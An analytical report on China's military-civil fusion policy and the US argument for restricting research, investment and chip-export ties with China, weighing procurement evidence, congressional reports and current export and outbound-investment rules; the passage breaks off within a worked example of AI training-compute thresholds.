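# Military-civil fusion and the US case against research, investment and technology ties with China

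## What military-civil fusion is and how it became a US security concern

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is China's policy of linking civilian research and industry with its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and its defence industry. Communist Party officials use it to draw universities, private technology firms and state-owned companies into military work, and to move military technology into the civilian economy. The policy is most relevant to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses and includes most of AI. Since about 2018, US officials, legislators and analysts have cited the policy as a reason to restrict research partnerships, investment and exports involving China.

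Much of military-civil fusion is ordinary civil-military integration, the sharing of technology, people and production between the civilian and defence sectors. The United States has wanted more of this for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, defined the term in *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994) as uniting the defence industrial base with the larger commercial one, so that the same technologies, workers, equipment and factories can meet both military and commercial needs. During the Cold War, special accounting rules and military specifications had separated American arms makers from commercial industry, which raised prices and kept the forces away from fast-moving commercial technology. The Office of Technology Assessment expected integration to save money, though less than its advocates had promised.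 Its main remedy was to change purchasing law, and companies that disliked the terms could choose not to take part.

American critics of MCF say it differs from the US system in whether companies can refuse to take part. Liza Tobin, the National Security Council's director for China from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China for *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) that the American system is based on consent: "The private sector can opt out." In China, according to Tobin, the party is above the law, and foreign companies sometimes find others using their inventions without their agreement. Much of the later argument depends on whether Chinese firms and researchers really have no choice.

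### From "combination" to "fusion"

Chinese leaders had the idea long before they called it military-civil fusion. *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion* (2021), a monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank hawkish on China, traces it to Mao Zedong and the founding of the People's Republic, when the party called it "military-civil combination". Under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, it mostly meant turning military industry to civilian production, and arms factories made motorcycles and household appliances. FDD dates the word "fusion" to the late 1990s and to Hu Jintao, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. Hu publicly endorsed it in 2007, as China's leader, calling for "military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics".

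Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2014 or 2015 (American accounts differ on the year). The phrase appears at least ten times in the Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020, and in 2017 Xi became chair of a new party body, the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) counts 26 senior leaders on the commission, drawn from the party's top committee, the government and the military command. Their job was to coordinate ministries, state companies and the armed forces, which no one at the top had done in earlier efforts.

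Lee, an Australian army officer writing for the US Marine Corps University, describes six lines of work in military-civil fusion. The state is to join the defence and civilian industrial bases, integrate military and civilian science, pool expertise, build military requirements into civilian infrastructure, use civilian logistics for military purposes and expand plans for mobilisation in a crisis. Much of this has little to do with advanced technology. For example, the PLA's logistics force and air force have signed cooperation agreements with parcel and freight companies such as JD Logistics.

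Ten state-owned groups, including the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), form what FDD calls the backbone of China's defence industry. MCF opens part of this closed market by letting more civilian companies do classified research and produce weapons. But state-owned enterprises still dominate the sector, as the Pentagon reported to Congress in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), and Lee notes that many private technology firms see more money in commercial work.

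The state also invests in companies through the National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund, which it set up in 2018. The fund's largest shareholders are the finance ministry, CETC and AVIC. By September 2024 it had invested in more than 150 listed and private companies, according to The Wire China, and 99 of those investments were still active.

Universities take part in military-civil fusion (MCF) through joint laboratories and research funding. Lee reports that several hundred have signed up for MCF initiatives, and that many have set up their own MCF platforms and national defence laboratories. To take part, a university must reorganise itself to comply with the party's secrecy rules and submit to repeated inspections.

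Seven Chinese universities are known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence": Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry, and they have trained engineers for arms makers since long before the term "military-civil fusion" was in use. A foreign scientist who works with any of them is dealing with part of the defence establishment, but whether that is true at a general university with a single defence laboratory depends on the department and the project.

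### The phrase goes out of use

In its early years the Chinese government advertised the policy through published plans, trade fairs and open scholarly research. As foreign criticism mounted, the authorities censored the term in 2019, according to Tai Ming Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023). The term does not appear in the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025. The Wire China found that at least 18 listed companies that had taken money from the national fund altered its name in their shareholder reports, either deleting the characters for "military-civil fusion" or covering them with asterisks. Tobin credits American officials for the retreat from the term ("We made it radioactive") and reads the altered names as an attempt to hide from US sanctions.

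The successor term is "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". War on the Rocks has pointed out that Xi used it together with "military-civil fusion" in a report to the party congress of October 2017, so it does not look like a term invented as a cover name. Cheung, who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, searched five major Chinese outlets and found fewer than 20 mentions a year on average from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi spoke about it to military delegates that March. Cheung regards it as a larger undertaking that includes MCF and aims to join economic, technological and security planning at the highest level and to prepare for a possible major war. The fusion commission is still in charge and has kept its name.

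In late 2025, party documents used the phrase "new quality combat forces" for combining emerging technologies with military capabilities, which the Jamestown Foundation ties to the same strategic system. Chinese officials now seldom use "military-civil fusion" in public, but the work continues under other names. An analyst who searches for the term in documents written after 2019 will therefore miss a good deal of the evidence, and a company's failure to mention fusion doesn't show whether it is involved.

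### Washington takes it up

Before the first Trump administration, MCF was a niche topic for people who followed the Chinese military closely. Then the vice president, the secretary of state, senior officials at the State and Defense Departments and members of Congress began invoking it to justify a broad range of policies, according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The interest was bipartisan. In September 2019 two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Gallagher, and two Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Ruben Gallego, wrote to the defence secretary urging the use of every available power against the strategy, "including powers that have lain dormant for years".

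Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, took the message to the technology industry in a speech to the Silicon Valley Leadership Group in San Francisco on 13 January 2020. He said that many of the most innovative American companies "have formed partnerships with the Chinese government and companies that are linked to ...", the Washington Examiner reported. He asked the audience to make sure that American technology did not "power a truly Orwellian surveillance state". The South China Morning Post (2020) observed that the timing was awkward, because the two governments were due to sign a partial trade deal two days later.

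On 12 March an unnamed senior official briefed reporters at the State Department. The transcript, *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020), contains the strongest form of the claim that China compels companies to share technology with its military. The official said the Chinese side of any joint venture must pass useful technology on to the PLA "under penalty of law". When a reporter asked about the telecoms company Huawei, the official cited the national security law and the national intelligence law, which together oblige any Chinese person or entity to cooperate with the security and intelligence services on request. On its face, this duty is narrower than the one the official had just described, because it does not require companies to give the PLA whatever technology might be useful.

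When pressed for a "down-to-Earth example", the official cited China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company that US prosecutors had indicted in 2016 over nuclear technology. The Chinese military had been working on a small modular reactor, then passed the project to the company, which was now looking for foreign partners to help develop it. The case shows how an outside firm could contribute to a military programme without knowing it. The official also denied that the aim was to end trade or research with China, and called any such attempt "a fool's errand".

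Christopher Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state who led on the subject, published an article four days later. Ford granted that most governments encourage innovation and want good technology for their armed forces, but argued that MCF is "nothing like what normal countries do", because the state's coercive power leaves no one within its reach any choice. Much of the article is Ford's account of the history, in which British gunboats humiliated China in the Opium War, Chinese strategists concluded that military technology decides which state stands at the centre of the world, and Xi now intends China to lead the next military revolution. The State Department collected these texts on a campaign page, *The Chinese Communist Party's Military-Civil Fusion Policy*, alongside Ford's talks to the US Chamber of Commerce, the Naval Academy and a conference of the FBI and the Commerce Department.

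### The fact sheet

The most concise statement of the U.S. case is an undated one-page document that the State Department released in May 2020. It has no footnotes, and some of its claims are better supported than others.

The department wrote that MCF is the party's strategy for building a "world class military" by 2049. It added that the party wants the most technologically advanced military in the world, which goes beyond "world class". Ford went further, writing that Xi had decreed capabilities superior to any other military's. The 2049 date and the phrase "world class military" are China's own, and the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, still cites them. The department's description of MCF mentions the economic half of the policy only in passing, when it refers to innovations that serve both economic and military ends. At the March briefing, the official had called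 the objective "twofold", to build up the armed forces and the civilian high-technology sector together.

The department had good grounds for writing that MCF means eliminating the barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and commerce, since Chinese leaders had said so openly for a decade. But that definition describes only an aim. It would also fit the aim of the American reforms of 1994, and it does not show how far China has lowered the barriers.

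The department's case depends mostly on its claim about foreign technology. It says the party is "acquiring and diverting the world's cutting-edge technologies" through investment, talent recruitment programmes, academic collaboration, forced transfer, intelligence gathering and theft. The list mixes lawful and unlawful conduct, and the page gives no cases or figures to show the share of each. Its only concrete detail concerns the China Scholarship Council, a state body that funds study abroad and requires its scholars to report on their research to Chinese diplomats.

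It is also unclear how much of this belongs to MCF. Ford conceded that acquiring foreign technology, including by theft, was "nothing new" for China. The six lines of work in Lee's account are about organising resources at home, and technology stolen abroad could feed into them without the theft being part of the policy. The Pentagon's 2025 report does make the connection, calling espionage against American technology "probably" central to the strategy. Research universities were most worried by a different sentence, in which the department asserted that joint research institutions, academia and private firms were helping to build the PLA's future systems, "often without their knowledge or consent". If that is right, a university could be helping the PLA even when its partner is acting in good faith.

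In a paragraph mostly about AI, the department wrote that the party expects AI to drive the next revolution in military affairs, believes the first country to apply it to warfare will dominate, and wants to be the first to achieve "intelligent warfare". The first of these claims is well supported. The PLA's published goals for 2027 include faster "intelligentization", its word for bringing AI and autonomous systems into the force, and the Pentagon also says that Chinese planners expect such a revolution. The belief that the first country to apply AI will dominate is a stronger doctrine, and the page cites no Chinese text for it.

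The fact sheet does not include the claim of compulsion that was prominent at the March briefing. The department wrote instead that MCF "allows" a growing number of civilian enterprises to take on classified military work.

### Who carried the argument on

After Pompeo and Ford left office in January 2021, the State Department continued to apply their argument to visas. The Defense Department regularly covered MCF in its annual report on China. In June 2020 it had also begun publishing a list of Chinese military companies that Congress had requested two decades earlier. In January 2023 the House of Representatives created a Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its first chairman was Mike Gallagher, one of the four signers of the 2019 letter. The current chairman, John Moolenaar, has made university research ties one of its main targets.

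Outside government, FDD takes the widest view of the threat. In the 2021 monograph it called the 44 companies then on the Pentagon's list "just the tip of the iceberg" and said Boston's purchase of Chinese subway cars was one way MCF could give China leverage. In December 2025 it was still arguing that Washington "must target" the programme (FDD 2025). Kania and Laskai at CNAS accept that the concerns are legitimate, but in an article for Defense One (2021) they called the Trump administration's messaging "oft-hyperbolic" and cited the attempted TikTok ban as an example of a measure with little evidence behind it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies the PLA's purchasing records, and people on both sides cite its findings on who supplies the Chinese military with AI.

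## The case for cutting ties

The hawks' argument does not require proof that any particular laboratory or company has helped the Chinese military. It starts from what the Chinese state is able to do and how little outsiders can see. No single document sets it out in full, but the State Department's papers of 2020 and the House Select Committee's later reports contain the parts. Put together, they look like this:

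1. The Chinese state can order civilian universities and companies to serve the PLA, or induce them to with money, contracts and status.
2. AI knowledge moves easily from civilian to military use. Software that coordinates a fleet of delivery drones can help coordinate armed ones.
3. An American university, investor or exporter cannot reliably find out who will end up using what it shares, funds or sells.
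4. Checking ties one by one will therefore let through many that help the PLA, so the United States should bar whole categories of partner.

The argument is strong largely because it doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith. A computer scientist in Shanghai may care only about publishing and may sincerely promise an American partner that the work is civilian, but the promise doesn't bind the university, its defence laboratory or the state. Wrongly allowing a project is also worse than wrongly refusing one, because a refusal means a lost paper or sale, while no one can take back know-how once a weapons laboratory has it.

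### The National Intelligence Law

To argue that the state can give orders, hawks usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which imposes a duty to help the intelligence services on request. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report on Pentagon-funded research, describes the law as an anchor of a system designed to "absorb and divert human and intellectual capital". The House Education and Workforce Committee's *Compromised Independence* (2026), a report on Harvard University produced jointly with the Select Committee, repeats the passage almost word for word. Neither passage quotes an article of the law or cites a case of the authorities applying it to a university or an AI company.

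If an intelligence officer can use China's National Intelligence Law to demand what a Chinese partner knows, then contracts promising confidentiality or civilian use, a common safeguard, are less reliable than they look. But the law only creates a duty to help the intelligence services, so on its own it is weak evidence that every Chinese engineer is at the PLA's disposal.

There is better evidence for inducement than for compulsion. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists a series of government directives on bringing foreign technology to China. One, issued by five ministries in 2001, encouraged Chinese students and scholars abroad to take part-time posts at Chinese universities, do commissioned research for Chinese bodies, file patents in China, and use foreign laboratories and funding to develop technology for China. Most of this concerns economic development as much as defence, and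 the circular encourages these activities rather than requiring them. That hardly matters to the hawks' case, since a scientist who helps the PLA for a grant helps it as much as one who is forced to.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

Purchasing records show who does AI-related work for the PLA. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices using keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, virtual reality and data labelling as well as AI models, but excludes anything medical.

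At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The detailed analysis covers the 338 that won two or more, with subsidiaries' contracts credited to their parent organisations, and sorts them into three groups. A "nontraditional vendor" here is any company that does not report state ownership.

| Group | Organisations | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
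| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Eleven of the fifteen biggest contract winners still came from the old defence establishment, as state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions. CETC won 90 contracts, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and the Seven Sons won 114 between them. Yet nontraditional vendors made up more than 70 percent of the 338 vendors and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Most of them are small suppliers, and only one, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

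iFlytek Digital shows why hawks distrust labels. iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2019, owned the company until 2021. It then sold its shares, but the new owners' ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. One of iFlytek Digital's military contracts is for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System", which is close to what iFlytek makes for civilians. McFaul and colleagues expect that many other nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state, so their count of 243 probably overstates how many PLA suppliers are independent.

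The university results are the most direct evidence on whether screening can work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, publishes a tracker that rates Chinese universities by defence risk, and many Western universities could reasonably rely on a tool like it. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and omitted eight. East China Normal University, rated "low risk", won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles model their surroundings. An American who checked the tracker and then worked with the university would have been working with a PLA supplier.

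However, three analysts found all this in public documents, which suggests that outsiders could learn much more about end users than they know now, at least for unclassified work. The evidence is therefore a reason to improve screening as well as a reason to doubt that it can work.

The study also gives little support to the claim that companies are forced to work for the military. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts, apparently by choice. McFaul and colleagues point out that military suppliers receive subsidies and prestige, can earn higher margins than in civilian markets, and can use one public contract to win others that the PLA never advertises. The study cannot establish whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern, since China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway. The awards with published values totalled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part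 of Chinese military spending, and the data exclude classified purchases.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted tools to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, generate deepfakes, and use news and social media to forecast unrest. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

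Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months, which the paper takes as a sign of experiments and prototypes. It suggests that the PLA was so specific in public because it wanted to reach commercial firms outside the defence industry. The paper does not establish whether any of the systems worked or went into service. The requests are no longer online, and the paper cites none of them individually because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretations.

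McFaul and colleagues at CSET accept much of the hawks' description of China but reject their conclusion. They warn that blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities could disrupt productive partnerships and weaken American science, and they ask for "granular" assessments of risk instead. In a passage from The Wall Street Journal's coverage of the study that CSET reproduces, Bresnick said, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy." To McFaul, the range of technologies in the data also shows how limited America's ability to constrain the PLA is. If hundreds of Chinese firms can supply the PLA, barring Americans from dealing with them may not slow it much.

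### Exports and investment

The argument applies to three kinds of tie, and the physical evidence is strongest for exports. In 2015 the Commerce Department put the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American processors and boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. According to the House Education and Workforce Committee, the department believed the machines had a role in nuclear explosive work.

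The route can be less direct with AI chips. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips, and for language models trained on American hardware, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A chip that a civilian firm keeps can therefore still serve the PLA through a model trained on it, and no check on the chip's location would catch this. Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser export controls would make the PLA's work easier, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) makes the same case using procurement documents. But a request does not show that the PLA received anything, and the February study does not count the requests or the chips delivered. The evidence of American supply is weaker for software, since DeepSeek's models are Chinese.

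Hawks object to more than the money that American investors provide. A venture capital firm may also introduce a Chinese start-up to customers, help it hire and advise it on how to grow, and a start-up that can raise money at home may value this help more than the money. The CSET data make the worry plausible. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and nearly all the firms with less than $10 million in registered capital belong to this group, so these companies are the age and size that venture investors look for.

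The case for cutting investment ties has less evidence behind it than the case for cutting research or technology ties. McFaul and colleagues recorded each organisation's age, location, registered capital and parent, but not its foreign shareholders. They say only that the new mix of suppliers complicates the screening of outbound investment. Their best example of a private firm succeeding in weapons is Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden's large early investors were two Chinese regional governments.

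### Joint research

In a research partnership, hawks worry most about know-how that never appears in the published paper, such as which approaches failed and how to get an unreliable system to run. Partners may also share data, and the PLA buys data collection and labelling. Researchers can also take their training to China. The House Education and Workforce Committee describes two former members of a Harvard physicist's group who went there. One joined a laboratory that had promised to build "Military-Civil Fusion innovation platforms", and the other went to Tsinghua University and published with colleagues at Beihang. Their field was optics, but AI researchers would take their training with them in the same way. When a federal grant supports the American side, taxpayers have helped to pay for whatever the Chinese side learns.

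*CCP on the Quad*, a report House committees published in September 2024, found over 8,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 that had US government funding and co-authors in China. The House Select Committee on China says the funding "enabled major advancements by China" in AI and other fields, but a count of papers cannot show that.

*Fox in the Henhouse* followed in September 2025 with a narrower search. Using a commercial publications database, the House Select Committee on the CCP found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had a Chinese collaborator. It traced the Chinese institutions, mainly through Chinese-language sources, and classed over 700 of the papers as collaborations with China's "defense research and industrial base".

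That category is broad. It includes the PLA, the Seven Sons, arms conglomerates and defence laboratories, but also any university that SASTIND, the state agency for defence science and industry, helps to run. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Sun Yat-sen University, both large general universities, are on the list. So some of the 700 papers involve PLA scientists, while others involve researchers who may have had no contact with PLA scientists. The committee also acknowledges that many of the grants began before the period it studied, so some of the papers reflect decisions made under earlier rules.

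The House Select Committee on China's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), was less careful than the report. It raised the number of defence-linked papers to "approximately 800" and put the taxpayer funding at more than $2.5 billion. Its headline said the billions went "to fund Chinese military apparatus". The sum appears to be the value of the American projects, and a Chinese co-author on a paper from a project does not show that any of the project's money went to China.

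The Harvard investigation, announced on 13 August 2026 in the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026), used a simpler count. The committees found more than 140 publications with at least one Harvard-affiliated author and one from the Seven Sons, whose defence ties are beyond dispute. But the count covers every subject, not just AI, with engineering the most common, and it includes papers whether or not the US government funded them.

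The interviews and documents are more useful than the total. Much of this research was legal, partly because US export rules leave fundamental research largely unrestricted. Harvard's compliance staff saw their job as following the law, and one official, asked about Beihang, answered, "I want my researchers to follow the law." The House Education and Workforce Committee complains that Harvard treats legality "as the ceiling rather than the floor". Guidance at Harvard Medical School was to look for exact matches when checking names against sanctions lists, so a variant spelling could be missed. Harvard took months to produce a list for investigators of the Chinese universities it worked with, and the list had fewer than 50 entries. This is good evidence that a rich university was screening badly, though better software and a central register would fix some of the problems.

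### From a Navy grant to Beihang

One AI case in *Fox in the Henhouse* can mostly be traced. The Office of Naval Research awarded a grant, running through 2026, for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems". That grant, along with money from the Army Research Office and NASA, supported a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes. These are mathematical models of a series of choices in which each action changes the situation, partly by chance. The aim is to find the policy that does best over the whole series. The models are a basic tool for planning and for reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward.

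The paper's American authors worked at Arizona State University and the University of Texas at Austin, and their Chinese co-authors at Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons and has been on the Entity List since 2001 because of its work on rockets and unmanned aircraft. It was also among the fifteen biggest winners in CSET's contract data. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts, including one for research on controlling a "Neural Network Decision-Making Module". The Navy was therefore funding research on autonomous swarms that involved two suppliers of AI to the PLA, one of them already on the Entity List. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the paper may also have broken the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from bilateral work with China without special clearance.

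The collaboration with Beihang was a real failure of oversight, and it is hard to see why the Navy would want such a partner on the grant. But the committee does not say what the Chinese authors contributed, where they did the work, or what they gained from it that a reader of the published article could not. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1950s. Because Beihang was already on a public list, a rule against research with listed institutions would have stopped the collaboration without barring work with unlisted ones. The case is therefore stronger evidence for enforcing lists than for the claim that lists cannot work.

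### Contact and military gain

The hawks' case for cutting a tie also depends on a premise they seldom state, that the tie gives the PLA something it would otherwise have lacked or got later. The contract data cannot establish this, because they show Chinese organisations supplying the Chinese military but do not trace where the skills came from. Co-authorship shows that two people worked together, but the benefit may have gone mostly one way. According to the notes in a 2023 paper on magnetic materials by Harvard and National University of Defense Technology researchers, the Chinese side helped initiate the work and the Harvard author helped analyse the data. Such notes provide at least some evidence of what each side contributed.

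*Fox in the Henhouse* does claim that some research with Americans benefited China's military. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that American participation in hypersonics research directly supported PLA weapons development, and that joint work on nitrogen "allegedly" led to advances in explosives. Its most striking evidence is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which credits a 12-year partnership with an American professor with helping China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons". An institution has reasons to exaggerate the success of its own partnership, but this is the right kind of evidence because a Chinese source names a military benefit and ties it to a particular American. None of the three examples concerns AI.

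Researchers could look for the effect in AI by matching CSET's list of contract winners against publication records, to see whether laboratories with American co-authors win more military work than similar laboratories without them. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the best laboratories attract both foreign partners and PLA contracts.

Hawks can fairly reply that the PLA will not publish the proof, and that by the time anyone can trace a weapon's technology to its source, it is too late to act. That is a reason to accept weaker evidence when the partner is Beihang and the subject is drone swarms, but a much weaker reason when the partner is a general university and the subject is medical imaging. If the mere possibility of hidden military use were enough to justify cutting ties, the US would have to cut almost every technical tie with China, which the State Department's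 own official dismissed in 2020 as a fool's errand.

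## The restrictions the argument has justified

Successive US administrations and Congress have dealt with military-civil fusion (MCF) through measures added to older systems for controlling exports, investment, visas and research grants, rather than through a single law. Some of these measures name MCF in their official texts, some describe it without using the name, and some do not mention it.

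| Measure | Run by | Covers | Forbids | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Named foreign bodies | Unlicensed exports of controlled goods and technology | In force |
| Military end-user rule (2020) | Commerce | Military users in China, listed or not | Unlicensed exports of certain goods | In force |
| AI chip controls (2022) | Commerce | All buyers in China | Unlicensed exports of powerful chips | In force, eased in January 2026 |
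| Affiliates Rule (2025) | Commerce | Firms at least half owned by listed bodies | Same as the Entity List | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Securities ban (2020) | Treasury | Named military and surveillance companies | Buying their shares and bonds | In force, revised in 2021 |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | "Chinese military companies" | Pentagon contracts with them | In force |
| Outbound investment rule | Treasury | Chinese AI, chip and quantum firms | Some investments; others need notice | In force; new rules due March 2027 |
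| Visa proclamation (2020) | State | Chinese graduate students and researchers with MCF ties | Entry on student and exchange visas | In force |
| Section 1286 list | Pentagon | About 130 foreign institutions | Pentagon-funded research with them | Updated July 2026 |
| Science foundation ban | National Science Foundation | Bodies on 12 US lists | Foundation-funded research with them | Planned for fiscal year 2027 |
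| SIRA Act | Congress | Bodies on US restricted lists | Any federally funded research with them | Bill |

### Exports

The Entity List dates from 1997, long before MCF became a concern in Washington. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a listed body, and the Commerce Department often starts from a presumption of refusal. The general test for listing is whether a body threatens US national security or foreign policy. It does not mention MCF, though some individual listings do. When the department added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020, it cited the MCF doctrine and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the defence industry.

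A listing restricts exports and little else. It doesn't stop an American from buying a listed company's shares, and because export rules largely exempt fundamental research, a professor can usually publish with a listed university without a licence. That is how Beihang researchers could co-author papers funded by Pentagon grants even though the university had been on the list for more than twenty years.

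The military end-user rule depends on what the buyer does. Until 2020 the version for China covered goods meant for a military use. In April 2020 the Commerce Department added more types of goods and extended the rule to military users, so that a sale to one of them needed a licence even if the goods were for a civilian use. Military users include the armed forces, the police, intelligence services and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, and exporters have to find out which buyers qualify. The department warned that this would take extra care because of China's "widespread civil-military integration", its phrase for what the State Department was by then calling military-civil fusion. The Commerce Department later published a list of some military users, but the rule also covers users who are not on it.

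Both rules assume that an exporter can tell a military buyer from a civilian one. In October 2022 the Commerce Department gave up that assumption for the most powerful AI chips and required a licence to send them to anyone in China, citing the MCF strategy among its reasons. The rule first covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, which matter when thousands of chips train one model. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test, which brought those chips under the controls.

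The second Trump administration has partly relaxed the restrictions on chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department began judging export applications for chips of roughly that power case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Among other conditions, independent testers in the United States must examine the chips, and the buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. The department still presumed refusal for more powerful chips.

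Permission to sell an H200 depends partly on vetting the buyer, which the 2022 rule had treated as unworkable. Vetting also does not stop the PLA from using models that civilian companies train on American chips.

#### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

For years, a listed company could get around the Entity List by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 was meant to prevent this. Under the rule, a company automatically faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), a notice from the Commerce Department's export-control office. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, the firm would be covered.

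The test would probably have missed iFlytek Digital, because the rule counts shares held by listed bodies, not by their executives.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed a trade truce, under which Washington would suspend the rule for a year and Beijing would suspend new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The suspension began on 10 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The rule will return then unless the bureau acts again.

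Neither notice mentions the truce or MCF. In the first, the bureau wrote that it would keep evaluating the security interests involved during the year. It also estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications. That is a small number for a rule that alarmed Beijing enough to become a bargaining chip, but the estimate leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying.

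### Investment

Trump's November 2020 order barred Americans from buying publicly traded securities of Chinese companies that the Pentagon had identified as military. The order adopts the compulsion claim, stating that through military-civil fusion China enlarges its military-industrial complex by "compelling civilian Chinese companies" to support military and intelligence work.

Some of the listings rested on thin evidence. In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi. The Pentagon had relied on the company's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. That June President Biden replaced the Pentagon's list, for the purposes of the investment ban, with a Treasury list of defence and surveillance-technology companies. His order also cites military-civil fusion.

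Section 1260H of the 2021 NDAA, the annual defence law, makes fusion part of the legal definition of a Chinese military company. A company qualifies if the PLA owns or controls it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the defence industry. A contributor can be a firm that has a military production licence, is based in a military-civil fusion zone, or is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, even through a research project. Many Chinese technology firms have some tie to that ministry, so the Pentagon has wide discretion over which ones to list. Listing does not itself ban trade or investment. Under a later law, however, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, or buy their products through other suppliers from 30 June 2027.

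None of this would stop a venture fund from backing a start-up that is on no list. Biden's order of August 2023 covered that case. It describes the threat in words close to those of the State Department's 2020 fact sheet, but leaves out the name "military-civil fusion". The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, implements the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) quotes the Treasury as targeting deals likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits". Hawks worry most about the intangible benefits.

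The Treasury does not review deals one by one. Investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, needs notice or is free of the rule. For AI, the answer depends on what a system is for and how much computation went into training it, counted in single arithmetic operations:

- **Banned:** investment in a company developing a system solely or intentionally for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, whatever its size, or any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The limit is 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data.
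- **Notice required:** investment in a company developing any other system trained with more than 10²³ operations, or a smaller one with certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

#### A worked example

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou offers a Californian venture fund 10 percent of its shares for $5 million. The start-up has trained a general language model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

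The fund is American and the start-up is Chinese, so the fund first looks for an exception. Publicly traded shares are exempt, but the start-up's shares are not publicly traded. The rule also exempts some commitments of up to $2 million by passive investors to pooled funds, but that exemption doesn't cover a fund buying shares directly.

The fund must then estimate the training computation. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

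6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²³

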